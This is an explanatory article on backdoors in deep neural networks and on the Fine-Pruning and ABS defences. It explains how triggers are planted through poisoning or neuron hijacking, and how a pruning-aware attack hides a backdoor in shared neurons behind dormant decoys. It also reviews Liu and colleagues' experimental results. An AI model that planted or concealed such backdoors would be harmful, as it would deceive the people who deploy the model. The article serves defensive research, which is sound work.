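# Fine-Pruning and Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) as Defences Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks

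## What is a backdoor in a neural network, and what can a defender do about it?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret signal, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the network performs about as well as one without a backdoor. When the trigger is present, it gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance, usually a particular class called the target label. Some researchers use the term "trojan" instead. Backdoors are a danger because training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a trained model. They receive a file of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code.

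Two early defences work on the network's individual neurons. In *Fine-Pruning*, Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed deleting neurons that stay quiet on ordinary inputs and then briefly retraining the rest. In *ABS*, Yingqi Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) proposed setting neurons to different values and observing how the output changes. ABS stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after electrical brain stimulation, a nineteenth-century technique in which researchers apply a current to neurons in a living brain and observe the reaction.

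### From an image to a label

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses a network that classifies American traffic signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs.

Such a network computes its answer in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron turns the numbers coming out of the previous layer into one new number, its activation:

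$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of input numbers (the pixels, for the first layer), $w$ is a list of weights, one per input, and $b$ is a constant called the bias. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and adds the bias. ReLU then sets a negative total to zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, weights 0.5 and −3, and a bias of 1. If the inputs are 4 and 0, the total is 3 and so is the activation. If they are 4 and 2, the total is −3 and the activation is zero. A neuron whose average activation over clean inputs is zero or close to it is dormant. Training adjusts all the weights and biases, over many labelled examples, until the network's answers match the labels as closely as the procedure can manage.

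Image networks rely mostly on convolutional layers. Each neuron in such a layer takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. Many neurons share one set of weights, called a filter, and apply it at different positions. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, which is in effect a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. The last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network has 256 channels. Fine-Pruning uses pruning "a neuron" from a convolutional layer to mean removing one whole output channel.

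The final layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one, using $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the class with the highest probability becomes the predicted label. A logit can rise a lot before the predicted label changes, so it is more informative to monitor than the label.

### A sticky note on a stop sign

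Gu and colleagues trained a clean version of the traffic-sign network on a dataset of 8,612 images. They then trained backdoored versions with the same architecture but different weights. In one of them, the trigger was a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. The backdoor was meant to make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when the trigger was present.

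Two quantities describe how well such an attack works. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey of the field, write them as probabilities over a test set:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}]$$

where $f$ is the network, $y$ is the correct label of image $x$, and $T(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added. An attacker wants both to be high.

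With the yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored network's clean accuracy averaged 89.3% over the three classes, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor, and the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time. Two other triggers, small pictures of a bomb and a flower, had slightly higher attack success rates of 94.2% and 93.7%. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck to it, and the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

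Covering part of the sign with a sticker explains only a small part of the errors. The honestly trained network still classified 82.0% of signs correctly with the yellow square on them, while a backdoored network that Gu and colleagues had trained to give a random wrong label whenever the square appeared classified only 1.3% correctly. The formula above does not fit this backdoor because it has no target label. For such untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues' fine-pruning paper defines the success rate as one minus the ratio of triggered accuracy to clean accuracy. With a clean accuracy of 86.4%, that comes to about 98.5%.

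Gu and colleagues then averaged the activations of the last convolutional layer over clean images and over triggered ones, and found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. Fine-pruning starts directly from this observation. ABS starts from the related idea that some neuron, when its activation is in the right range, makes the network output the target label whatever the image shows.

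A further experiment gives some causal support. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of the backdoored network and retrained the later layers on clean Swedish traffic signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might do. The new network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, while an equivalent network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived in weakened form. When they strengthened the connections into the suspicious neurons twentyfold, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The drop in clean accuracy suggests that these neurons are not quite as separate from the network's ordinary work as they appear in the activation maps.

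### Two ways in

The traffic-sign backdoor came from data poisoning. The attacker adds images with the trigger and the wrong label to the training set, and the network learns to associate a yellow square with "speed limit" as it would any other useful feature. In *BadNets* the attacker runs the whole training process, because the user has outsourced it. Weaker attackers, who can only slip examples into a dataset that somebody else will use, can also plant backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme of the American intelligence community, mention high success rates with as little as 0.005% of the training data poisoned. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues also covers "clean-label" attacks, in which every poisoned image keeps a plausible label, so a person checking the dataset would notice nothing wrong.

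The other route starts from a trained model. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, showed that an attacker can alter a published network and republish it without access to the original training data. The attacker picks a few internal neurons, constructs a trigger that strongly activates them, and retrains part of the network so that this activation leads to the target label. The ABS paper, which shares some authors with this one, calls the attack neuron hijacking. It takes minutes to hours, whereas the original training may have taken weeks. Across five networks, for tasks that included face recognition, speech recognition and driving, the attack raised the error rate on ordinary test data by an average of 2.35 percentage points, and the trigger worked about 97% of the time.

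An attacker who poisons the training data can choose any trigger, while neuron hijacking derives the trigger from the network's internals and so ties it to particular neurons from the start. Filtering the training data can help against poisoning, but not against an attacker who edits the finished weights. Rarer routes include malicious changes to the architecture and flipping individual bits in a computer's memory.

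### Why clean tests do not reveal it

A careful user who receives a model from outside will hold back some labelled images, run the model on them and accept it if its accuracy passes a threshold. A backdoored model can pass this test because the images contain no triggers and the attacker has taken care to preserve the model's accuracy on such clean images.

A backdoor can leave a network's accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues built 90 backdoored networks, one for every pair of original digit and target digit. The networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and in some cases 0.05 points lower. In the traffic-sign experiment, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow-square backdoor and to 76.3% with the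 bomb. But a user could notice this drop only by comparing the network with an honestly trained copy, and a user who had such a copy would not need the suspect model.

Users could test for a backdoor if they knew the trigger, but there are too many possible triggers to try them all. A trigger can be any pattern in any place, or it can have no fixed pattern, like a photo filter that changes every pixel in a way that depends on the image.

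### How serious the threat is

The report by Reese and colleagues comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, started in 2020. In January 2026 they judged the threat to be "real and strategic". They regard removing a backdoor completely, without harming the model's normal performance, as an unsolved scientific problem. They also describe large language models as a "security crisis", because the space of possible text triggers is too large for the older detection methods. Their conclusions call for some caution, because they ran the programme and worked in it, and its competitions used models that the test teams had backdoored on purpose. This is good evidence that backdoors are feasible and hard to find, but it does not show how many models in circulation carry one.

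In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues report more mixed results for image classifiers, the setting in which both fine-pruning and ABS were developed. They judge many of the classical tools effective against a fixed, reusable patch such as the yellow square, but less effective against triggers that vary from image to image and backdoors planted directly in the weights.

### Detecting a backdoor and repairing a model

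A defender with a suspect model can check whether it contains a backdoor, or try to remove any backdoor it may have. TrojAI began with detection alone and added repair in a 2022 extension. Reese and colleagues explain that it is often impractical to discard a valuable model every time a detector flags it.

ABS is a detector that classifies a model as backdoored or clean without changing its weights. If it flags a model, it also returns a reconstructed trigger and the label that the trigger produces. Fine-pruning is a repair method, which *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, places among those that remove backdoors by pruning neurons. It changes the model but does not determine whether the model had a backdoor, and a defender can apply it without knowing.

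Detection and repair also fail differently. A detector can raise a false alarm and lead its user to reject a good model. This is a real concern because TrojAI found that even clean networks learn exploitable shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. A failed repair is harder to notice, because the defender has no triggered images to test with and so cannot tell a partly removed backdoor from a fully removed one.

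Both methods require the defender to have the model itself. Someone who can only send queries to a model on another company's servers cannot use either.

| | Fine-pruning | ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Repair | Detection |
| Access to the model | The weights, with the freedom to change them | The weights, with the freedom to set single activations |
| Clean data | A clean validation set | At least one clean image per class |
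| Means to train the network | Needed for the second step | Not needed |
| Original training data | Not needed | Not needed |
| Knowledge of the trigger | Not needed | Not needed |
| Where the backdoor should sit | In neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, or in shared neurons that retraining will alter | In a neuron that can raise the target label by itself |

In practice, fine-pruning needs much more clean data than ABS. For the traffic-sign network, ABS would need three photographs, one per class. Liu and colleagues at Purdue chose this minimum because many published models come with at most one sample image per class. Fine-pruning needs enough images to measure accuracy reliably after each round of deletions and then to retrain the network.

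The two papers also assume different attackers. The fine-pruning paper allows an attacker who controls the entire training process and may even set weights by hand, but who cannot change the architecture the user specified or access the user's validation images. The ABS paper gives its attacker similar control over training but assumes that there is one trigger per target label and that it works on inputs of every class. It acknowledges that ABS may be ineffective where these assumptions do not hold, or where the backdoor needs several neurons acting together. The sticky-note attack is a borderline case because Gu and colleagues defined it, and measured its success, for stop signs only.

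## How does fine-pruning remove a backdoor?

Fine-pruning depends on a trained network having more neurons than its ordinary task needs, which is usually the case. Liu and colleagues infer this spare capacity from the success of backdoor attacks. If a traffic-sign network needed every neuron to classify signs, training it to react to a sticky note would make it noticeably less accurate on ordinary signs, but the loss is usually small. Gu and colleagues explain that an attacker who could change the architecture would add a second network to recognise the trigger and a final layer to override the normal answer. Because the user has fixed the architecture, the attacker has to fit the recogniser into the existing neurons.

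Networks have idle neurons even without an attacker. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18, a common image network with 3,904 convolutional filters, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A significant fraction of the filters died, meaning their output stayed below 0.01 on the training images. Most of them died early in training, and more died when the learning rate was high.

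Idle neurons can hold a backdoor, but their presence does not determine where training will put it. Liu and colleagues reproduced earlier attacks on a face-recognition network and a speech-recognition network, and in both they found neurons that were active only when the trigger was present, like those in the traffic-sign network.

### The procedure

1. Run clean validation images through the network and average each neuron's activation in the last convolutional layer.
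2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average, then measure accuracy on the clean images again.
3. Continue in increasing order of average activation until clean accuracy falls below a threshold set in advance.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

A "neuron" here is a whole channel, so its average activation covers every position in its feature map and every image. The defender can compute the ranking once, because neurons in the same layer do not feed into each other and deleting one does not change the others' activations.

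Steps 1 to 3 only require running the network. Step 4 trains it, but starts from the existing weights and uses a smaller learning rate (the size of each adjustment), because the final weights should be close to the old ones. Liu and colleagues could fine-tune AlexNet, an older image network that they used for speech, within an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

The stopping rule uses clean accuracy because the defender has no triggered images on which to measure attack success. The defender deletes as many neurons as the allowed drop in accuracy permits, hoping that the backdoor is among them. In their tests of pruning alone, Liu and colleagues stopped once accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. The defender can delete many neurons within this limit, since engineers who prune networks to reduce computation had already found that they could remove many neurons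 with little loss of accuracy.

Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer. They argue that later layers encode the features of earlier layers sparsely, with few neurons active for any one input, so deleting a neuron there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour. Experiments by Gu and colleagues also support pruning a late layer. Their handwritten-digit network had filters dedicated to the trigger in its first layer, but their traffic-sign network had no such filters there, only dedicated neurons in the last convolutional layer. Signs appear at many sizes and angles, and Gu and colleagues suggest that the network builds up its trigger detector over several layers, from edges and patches of colour to more complex shapes. The early filters for edges and colours also help the network recognise clean signs, so deleting them would make it worse at classifying those signs.

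### Three phases of pruning

Liu and colleagues observed that pruning has roughly three phases. The defender first deletes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which affects neither clean accuracy nor attack success. The defender then deletes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, so attack success falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the defender deletes neurons that clean inputs activate, and stops pruning when clean accuracy drops.

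The table illustrates this with average activations for an invented layer of four neurons. The last column is for a second version of the backdoor, discussed below.

| Neuron | Clean images | Triggered images, first version | Triggered images, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.02 | 4.0 | 0.02 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| D | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

In the first version, suppose B connects to the target label's logit with a weight of 3, and the correct class's logit would be 8 higher than the target's without B. On an average clean image, B adds 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 to the target's logit, which is too little to change the prediction. On a triggered image, it adds 3 × 4.0 = 12, so the network predicts the target label.

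The defender sees only the column for clean images and deletes A first, which has no effect. The defender then deletes B, which has almost no effect on clean images but removes the 12 points on which the backdoor depended, so the correct class leads by 8 again. When the defender deletes C, the network loses a feature it needs for clean images and its accuracy falls below the threshold. The defender puts C back and fine-tunes the network with C and D.

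The defender cannot tell when the second phase begins or ends, because clean accuracy barely changes during it. A strict threshold for accuracy loss can therefore end the pruning too early. For example, B's average activation of 0.02 might come from an activation of 0 on 99 out of 100 clean images and 2.0 on the other. If the network misclassifies that image without B, deleting B lowers accuracy by one percentage point. A defender who tolerates a loss of only half a point will then keep B, which leaves the backdoor in place.

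### Why fine-tuning alone can fail

Liu and colleagues argue that the defender needs to prune the network as well as fine-tune it, because fine-tuning on clean data leaves dormant neurons unchanged.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss (the measure of the network's error) changes with that weight. Take a neuron with inputs $x$, total $s = wx + b$ and activation $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(s)$. It feeds the totals $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of the next layer through outgoing weights $v_1, v_2, \dots$. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $u_j$, the chain rule gives

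$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = g_j\, a, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \Big(\sum_j g_j v_j\Big)\,\mathbf{1}[s>0]\; x$$

where $\mathbf{1}[s>0]$ is 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. If $s$ is negative on every clean image, then $a$ and $\mathbf{1}[s>0]$ are zero on every clean image, and so are both gradients. The same holds for the bias. Fine-tuning can run for as long as the defender likes without moving these weights, and the neuron will respond to the trigger exactly as before. These are also the neurons that pruning deletes first, which is why the two steps complement each other.

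The argument is exact for neuron A, which has no part in the backdoor, but only approximate for B. If B is active on one clean image in a hundred, that image produces a gradient. The gradient is probably small, because the network already classifies most clean images well and the $g_j$ are then close to zero. Liu and colleagues claim in one place that the weights of backdoor neurons stay unchanged, and in another make the weaker, safer claim that their gradients are close to zero.

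Weight decay, a common addition to training, pulls every weight towards zero even when the data supply no gradient. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed this effect in a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. When a neuron is inactive on every training input, the product of its outgoing weight and the length of its incoming weight vector, bias included, shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $t$ is the training time (learning rate times number of steps). The direction of the incoming weights stays fixed, so the neuron still responds to the same pattern, but more weakly. With $\lambda = 0.0005$, a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, $t$ is 10 and the product falls by about 1%. A short fine-tuning run with settings like these would barely weaken a backdoor this way, but a long run with strong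 decay could weaken it substantially.

The equations also treat the neuron's inputs as fixed, but in a deep network the earlier layers keep changing during fine-tuning because they receive gradients through other neurons. A dormant neuron may then receive different inputs and become active on clean images, or stop responding to the trigger. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues saw few inactive neurons recover during ordinary training, so this does not seem a dependable way to remove a backdoor.

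These gaps matter because fine-tuning alone sometimes removes a backdoor, as it did for one of the three networks that Liu and colleagues first tested. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports further examples, using a fixed trigger in the corner of the image. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with 2,500 clean images cut attack success from nearly 100% to 1.5%. On photographs of house numbers, attack success fell to 14% with 2,500 images but only to 63% with 250. The backdoors would have survived all of these runs if they had sat entirely in dormant neurons and nothing around those neurons had changed. The zero-gradient argument therefore explains how fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor, but does not show that it will.

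### A backdoor in a busy neuron

A backdoor does not always need a dormant neuron. Liu and colleagues point out that, because ReLU has no upper limit, a backdoor can encode its signal in how strongly a neuron fires rather than in which neuron fires. It can also signal by suppressing a neuron that clean inputs normally activate.

In the second version of the toy layer, the backdoor does not use B. C ranges from 0 to 3 on clean images, with an average of 1.1, and the trigger raises it to 9. A neuron E in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(C - 5)$ and feeds the target's logit with a weight of 3. E is always zero on clean images, but the trigger raises it to 4, which adds the same 12 points to the target's logit as before.

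Pruning proceeds as in the first version because the clean averages have not changed. The defender deletes A and B, finds that C can't be removed, and stops, leaving the backdoor intact. Liu and colleagues built a pruning-aware attack that puts the backdoor into shared neurons like C.

Fine-tuning changes C's weights, because C is active on clean images and its weights therefore receive gradients. If they change enough that the trigger produces 4 instead of 9, E stays at zero and the backdoor is gone. Liu and colleagues say that fine-tuning works against their own pruning-aware attack because clean and triggered inputs share neurons, so training on clean inputs also changes the weights that the backdoor uses.

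But changing those weights would remove the backdoor only as a side effect, because the clean loss depends on how the network responds to values of C between 0 and 3, and its response to a value of 9 makes no difference. The zero-gradient argument also still applies to E, which is dormant on clean images and sits in a later layer that fine-pruning does not prune. It can even apply to some of C's incoming weights. The gradient of each weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so if C gets its extreme value from an earlier neuron that only the trigger activates, the weight on that connection receives no gradient.

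Those changes may be small. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a backdoored CIFAR-10 network for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 5% of the clean training images. The trigger was a second image blended faintly into the whole photograph. Attack success fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.48%.

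Zhu and colleagues then looked at the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer. Most weights had hardly changed. In the first batch of fine-tuning, the gradients were about equally small for neurons that reacted strongly to the trigger and for those that did not. If dormancy had been the main obstacle, the backdoor neurons should have had smaller gradients than the rest. The better explanation here is that the network already fitted its clean images and had little left to learn from them. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) makes the same argument about any well-trained network with a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues measured these gradients for only one attack on one network, so their result does not refute the account by Liu and colleagues, but it does show a second way for fine-tuning to fail, which pruning dormant neurons does not fix.

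### Nearby minima and added noise

Liu and colleagues raise a general form of this problem. Fine-tuning continues training from weights the attacker chose. Gradient descent adjusts those weights to reduce the loss on clean data and stops at a local minimum, where no small change would reduce the loss further. If the attacker supplies weights close to a minimum that still contains the backdoor, fine-tuning will settle there. Liu and colleagues say they have no strong guarantee that an attacker cannot find such weights.

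Later work suggests that ordinary attacks often produce them without trying. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned networks carrying four different backdoors, using all the clean data available so that a shortage of images could not be the cause. They then examined networks along the straight line from the starting weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$ through the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and beyond:

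$$\theta_t = \theta_{\text{init}} + t\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{init}}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2$$

At $t = 1$, where fine-tuning had stopped, the clean loss was lower than at the start, but three of the four backdoors still worked. Only the simple patch attack of Gu and colleagues failed. Moving a little beyond $t = 1$ in the same direction reduced attack success substantially and hardly raised the clean loss, so fine-tuning had stopped too soon.

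Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakens a backdoor by moving the weights away from a minimum of the loss on triggered images with the attacker's labels. If the weights start at such a minimum, that loss should grow roughly with $t^2$, where $t$ is the distance they have moved. This holds only if the loss curves upwards in the direction the weights move. A minimum can be flat in some directions, and moving along one of them would leave the backdoor intact. The experiment by Wei and colleagues did not include pruning, so it is evidence about fine-tuning, the second step of fine-pruning, and not about the two steps combined.

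For such cases, Liu and colleagues suggest strengthening their method by adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. The noise also changes weights that gradients leave untouched. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found far fewer dead neurons when random noise drove the weight changes than under ordinary training. They attribute this to the random changes also moving the weights of dead neurons, which can make those neurons active again. With enough noise, the network must lose the backdoor, because its weights are effectively random again and fine-tuning becomes training from scratch. Liu and colleagues leave open how much noise that takes.

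In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, training from scratch on the 2,500 clean images reduced attack success to 0.4%, but clean accuracy was only 50%, compared with 84% after plain fine-tuning. Adding noise to one backdoored network, with no fine-tuning afterwards, reduced clean accuracy to 21%, and 97% of triggered images still received the target label. The 97% is hard to interpret, because a ruined network that gave every image the target label would score 100% on the same measure, with a clean accuracy of about 10%.

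Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, came closer to the original suggestion with classifiers that separate malicious software from harmless programs. They found that fine-tuning on clean data often led back to the backdoored behaviour, and attack success stayed above 99% on one set of Windows programs. Their method adds a little random noise before fine-tuning, but it also reverses the weight updates of suspected backdoor neurons in alternate rounds, so its success does not show how much the noise contributes.

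*BAN* (2024) describes a method that replaces random noise with changes to the neurons' weights and biases chosen to raise the loss on clean images as much as possible. The method then trains the network to give the correct labels despite those changes. In a backdoored network, such noise tends to push clean images towards the target label. In the toy layer, doubling C's weights and bias would double its activations, raising the highest clean values from 3 to 6. That is past the point where E starts to fire, so clean images alone would produce a gradient on the backdoor's weights.

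## How well did fine-pruning work in its first tests?

In 2018 Liu and colleagues tested fine-pruning on three networks, for recognising faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. They planted the backdoors themselves, following three recently published attacks, including the traffic-sign attack that Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had developed with Gu. Because they had the triggers, they could measure how often each backdoor still worked after every step, which a real defender cannot do.

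### The three networks

The face-recognition attack comes from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017). The trigger is a particular pair of sunglasses, and the backdoor makes the network identify anyone wearing them as one person the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues used DeepID, a face-recognition network with three shared convolutional layers, and a dataset of 100 images each of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. They trained on 90% of the images and kept the rest for testing. To plant the backdoor, they superimposed the sunglasses on the faces of 180 people and labelled them all as the target. The network then classified 97.8% of clean faces correctly and 100% of triggered faces as the target.

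This attacker had far more freedom than is necessary to plant a backdoor. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only slip a few examples into someone else's training set, and 57 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 90%. Liu and colleagues argue that a paper about a defence should assume a strong attacker, although a weak one suits a paper about attacks because it shows how little an attack requires.

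The speech test used AlexNet and recordings of the ten spoken digits, 3,000 for training and 1,684 for testing. The trigger was a fixed noise pattern added to the recording, which was meant to make the network answer with the next digit, so that a two became a three and a nine became a zero. Adding 300 triggered recordings to the training set produced a network with a clean accuracy of 99% and an attack success rate of 77%. The recordings and the idea come from the neuron-hijacking attack described earlier, but here the backdoor came from poisoned training data, so the experiment does not show how fine-pruning handles neuron hijacking.

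For the traffic-sign test, Liu and colleagues used the same network as Gu and colleagues, with a sticky note as the trigger. They reproduced the untargeted version of the attack because their other two attacks were targeted. They took 6,889 training images and added a triggered copy of each with a random wrong label, so half of the final training set was poisoned. The backdoored network had a clean accuracy of 85% on 1,724 test images, and the attack success rate was 99.2%.

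### Success without a target label

For the untargeted traffic-sign attack, Liu and colleagues use the measure described earlier, one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. Counting wrong answers alone would treat the network's ordinary mistakes, which affect about 15% of clean signs, as backdoor successes.

Even a network without a backdoor scores above zero on this measure, because the sticker hides part of the sign. The honestly trained network of Gu and colleagues had an accuracy of 82.0% with the sticker and 90.0% without it, which gives a score of 1 − 82.0/90.0, or about 9%. Even a perfect repair should not be expected to score much below that.

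For faces and digits, an attack counts as successful only if the network gives the attacker's chosen label, so the measure can make a repair look better than it is. If the repaired network mistakes someone in the sunglasses for a person other than the target, the attack has failed but the answer is still wrong, and with 1,283 people many such errors are possible. The published results give clean accuracy and attack success, but not accuracy on faces with the sunglasses. A success rate of 0% means that the network no longer mistakes people in the sunglasses for the target, though it may still fail to recognise them.

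### Pruning alone

Liu and colleagues first pruned the last convolutional layer without fine-tuning, and stopped once clean accuracy dropped by more than 4%. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. (The starting figures vary by about a percentage point within the paper.) Only the result for faces supports their description of all three pruned networks as "immune to backdoor attacks".

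Attack success fell sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. That range equals 174 to 210 channels in the speech and traffic-sign networks, which have 256 channels in that layer. Clean accuracy was still close to its original value at that point. A defender who stopped halfway through the layer would have left the backdoor in place and seen nothing wrong with the network's accuracy.

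The 4% limit was loose enough for these three networks, but the experiments give little help in choosing a limit for a different one.

### An attacker who expects pruning

The pruning-aware attack puts the backdoor into the few neurons that clean inputs also use. The other neurons stay dormant for both clean and backdoored inputs. They serve as decoys, because the defender prunes them first and doing so doesn't weaken the backdoor.

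In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on clean and triggered images alike. In the other two networks, only 3% to 15% of the neurons were active, or roughly 8 to 38 out of 256. Even with so few neurons active, attack success stayed about the same for faces and speech, though it fell from 99% to 90% for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues write that clean accuracy had not changed either, but in their table it fell from 84.9% to 82.0% for traffic signs.

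Pruning alone now failed on all three networks:

- **Faces:** Clean accuracy fell first while the backdoor kept working. By the time attack success dropped, clean accuracy was below 23%.
- **Speech:** Clean accuracy and attack success fell gradually together. Bringing attack success down to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% under the original attack.
- **Traffic signs:** Clean accuracy fell and attack success stayed high.

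Clean and triggered inputs can also share neurons when no attacker has planned it. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020), co-written by all three researchers who proposed fine-pruning, reports several backdoored networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Pruning those neurons caused a large loss of clean accuracy that retraining could not recover.

### Adding fine-tuning

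Liu and colleagues then compared fine-tuning alone with fine-pruning. The table gives their results in per cent. "Original" means the attack that was not designed to survive pruning.

| Network | Defence | Clean accuracy, original attack | Attack success, original attack | Clean accuracy, pruning-aware attack | Attack success, pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | None | 97.8 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
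| Faces | Fine-tuning | 97.8 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Faces | Fine-pruning | 97.8 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |
| Speech | None | 99.0 | 77.0 | 98.8 | 78.0 |
| Speech | Fine-tuning | 99.0 | 43.5 | 98.8 | 52.0 |
| Speech | Fine-pruning | 98.8 | 2.0 | 98.6 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs | None | 84.9 | 99.1 | 82.0 | 89.9 |
| Traffic signs | Fine-tuning | 85.7 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 41.9 |
| Traffic signs | Fine-pruning | 87.3 | 28.8 | 87.4 | 36.6 |

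Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 percentage points at most, and for traffic signs it raised it by 2.4 and 5.4 points. The rise probably had more to do with the starting network than with the defence, since the attacker had trained that network on a dataset in which half the labels were wrong, and fine-tuning alone also improved it. Fine-tuning took only a few minutes on powerful graphics processors.

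The speech results are the best evidence for combining the two steps. Under the original attack, fine-tuning alone left attack success at 43.5% and pruning alone left it at 13%, but together they reduced it to 2%. For traffic signs, most of the reduction came from pruning, which brought attack success down to 35% by itself. Fine-tuning lowered it by only about six more points, but also restored the clean accuracy lost in pruning.

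The face results do not show whether both steps are necessary, because fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely under both attacks. This is a little surprising because, according to Liu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues had earlier tried some limited retraining on clean data as a countermeasure and found it ineffective. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) later claimed that carefully designed fine-tuning is sufficient in general, so the 2018 comparison may partly reflect how well Liu and colleagues tuned the method when using fine-tuning alone.

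Fine-pruning weakened the traffic-sign backdoor but did not remove it. Liu and colleagues say that the remaining attack success rates of 29% and 37% should be read in light of the attacker's easier task, since any misclassification counts as a success. That is fair, but both rates are still well above the floor of about 9%. A success rate of 28.8% with a clean accuracy of 87.3% means that the repaired network classified 0.873 × (1 − 0.288), or about 62%, of the stickered signs correctly. The figure was about 55% under the pruning-aware attack, compared with 82% for the honestly trained network of Gu and colleagues.

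### Does the table support the explanation?

Results from only one of the three networks fit well with the idea that fine-tuning fails because the backdoor is in dormant neurons. If that is the reason, fine-tuning should work better against the pruning-aware attack, where the backdoor shares neurons with clean inputs, than against the original attack. For traffic signs it did, leaving 41.9% attack success compared with 92.1% for the original attack. For speech it did slightly worse, leaving 52.0% compared with 43.5%. For faces it removed the backdoor under both attacks, even though the original attack had produced clearly visible backdoor neurons.

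The speech results contain a second puzzle. Under the pruning-aware attack, fine-tuning alone left the backdoor with a 52.0% success rate, while fine-pruning reduced it to zero. Liu and colleagues say the two defences work equally well against this attack, because pruning removes only decoys and fine-tuning then eliminates the backdoor. The two did perform equally well for faces and nearly so for traffic signs. But deleting a neuron that outputs zero for every input does not change what the network computes, so deleting decoys should not have made such a difference for speech.

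Fine-pruning worked better here than the paper's explanation would predict, most likely because pruning continued past the decoys. The stopping rule lets the defender keep deleting neurons until clean accuracy drops, and by then some of the shared neurons may be gone too. In the speech network, deleting shared neurons weakened the backdoor gradually, which would have left less for fine-tuning to undo. Chance differences between training runs could also have contributed, since the table has one figure per condition and no measure of spread.

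### Choosing a defence without knowing the attack

A defender doesn't know whether the attacker has prepared for pruning. Liu and colleagues treat the choice as a game in which the defender's utility is clean accuracy minus attack success, and the attacker's utility is the negative of that. For the speech network, this gives:

| Defence | Original attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555 | 0.988 − 0.520 = 0.468 |
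| Fine-pruning | 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968 | 0.986 − 0.000 = 0.986 |

Fine-pruning gives the defender higher utility in both columns, so the defender should choose it whichever attack is used. Its worst-case utility is 0.968, compared with 0.468 for fine-tuning.

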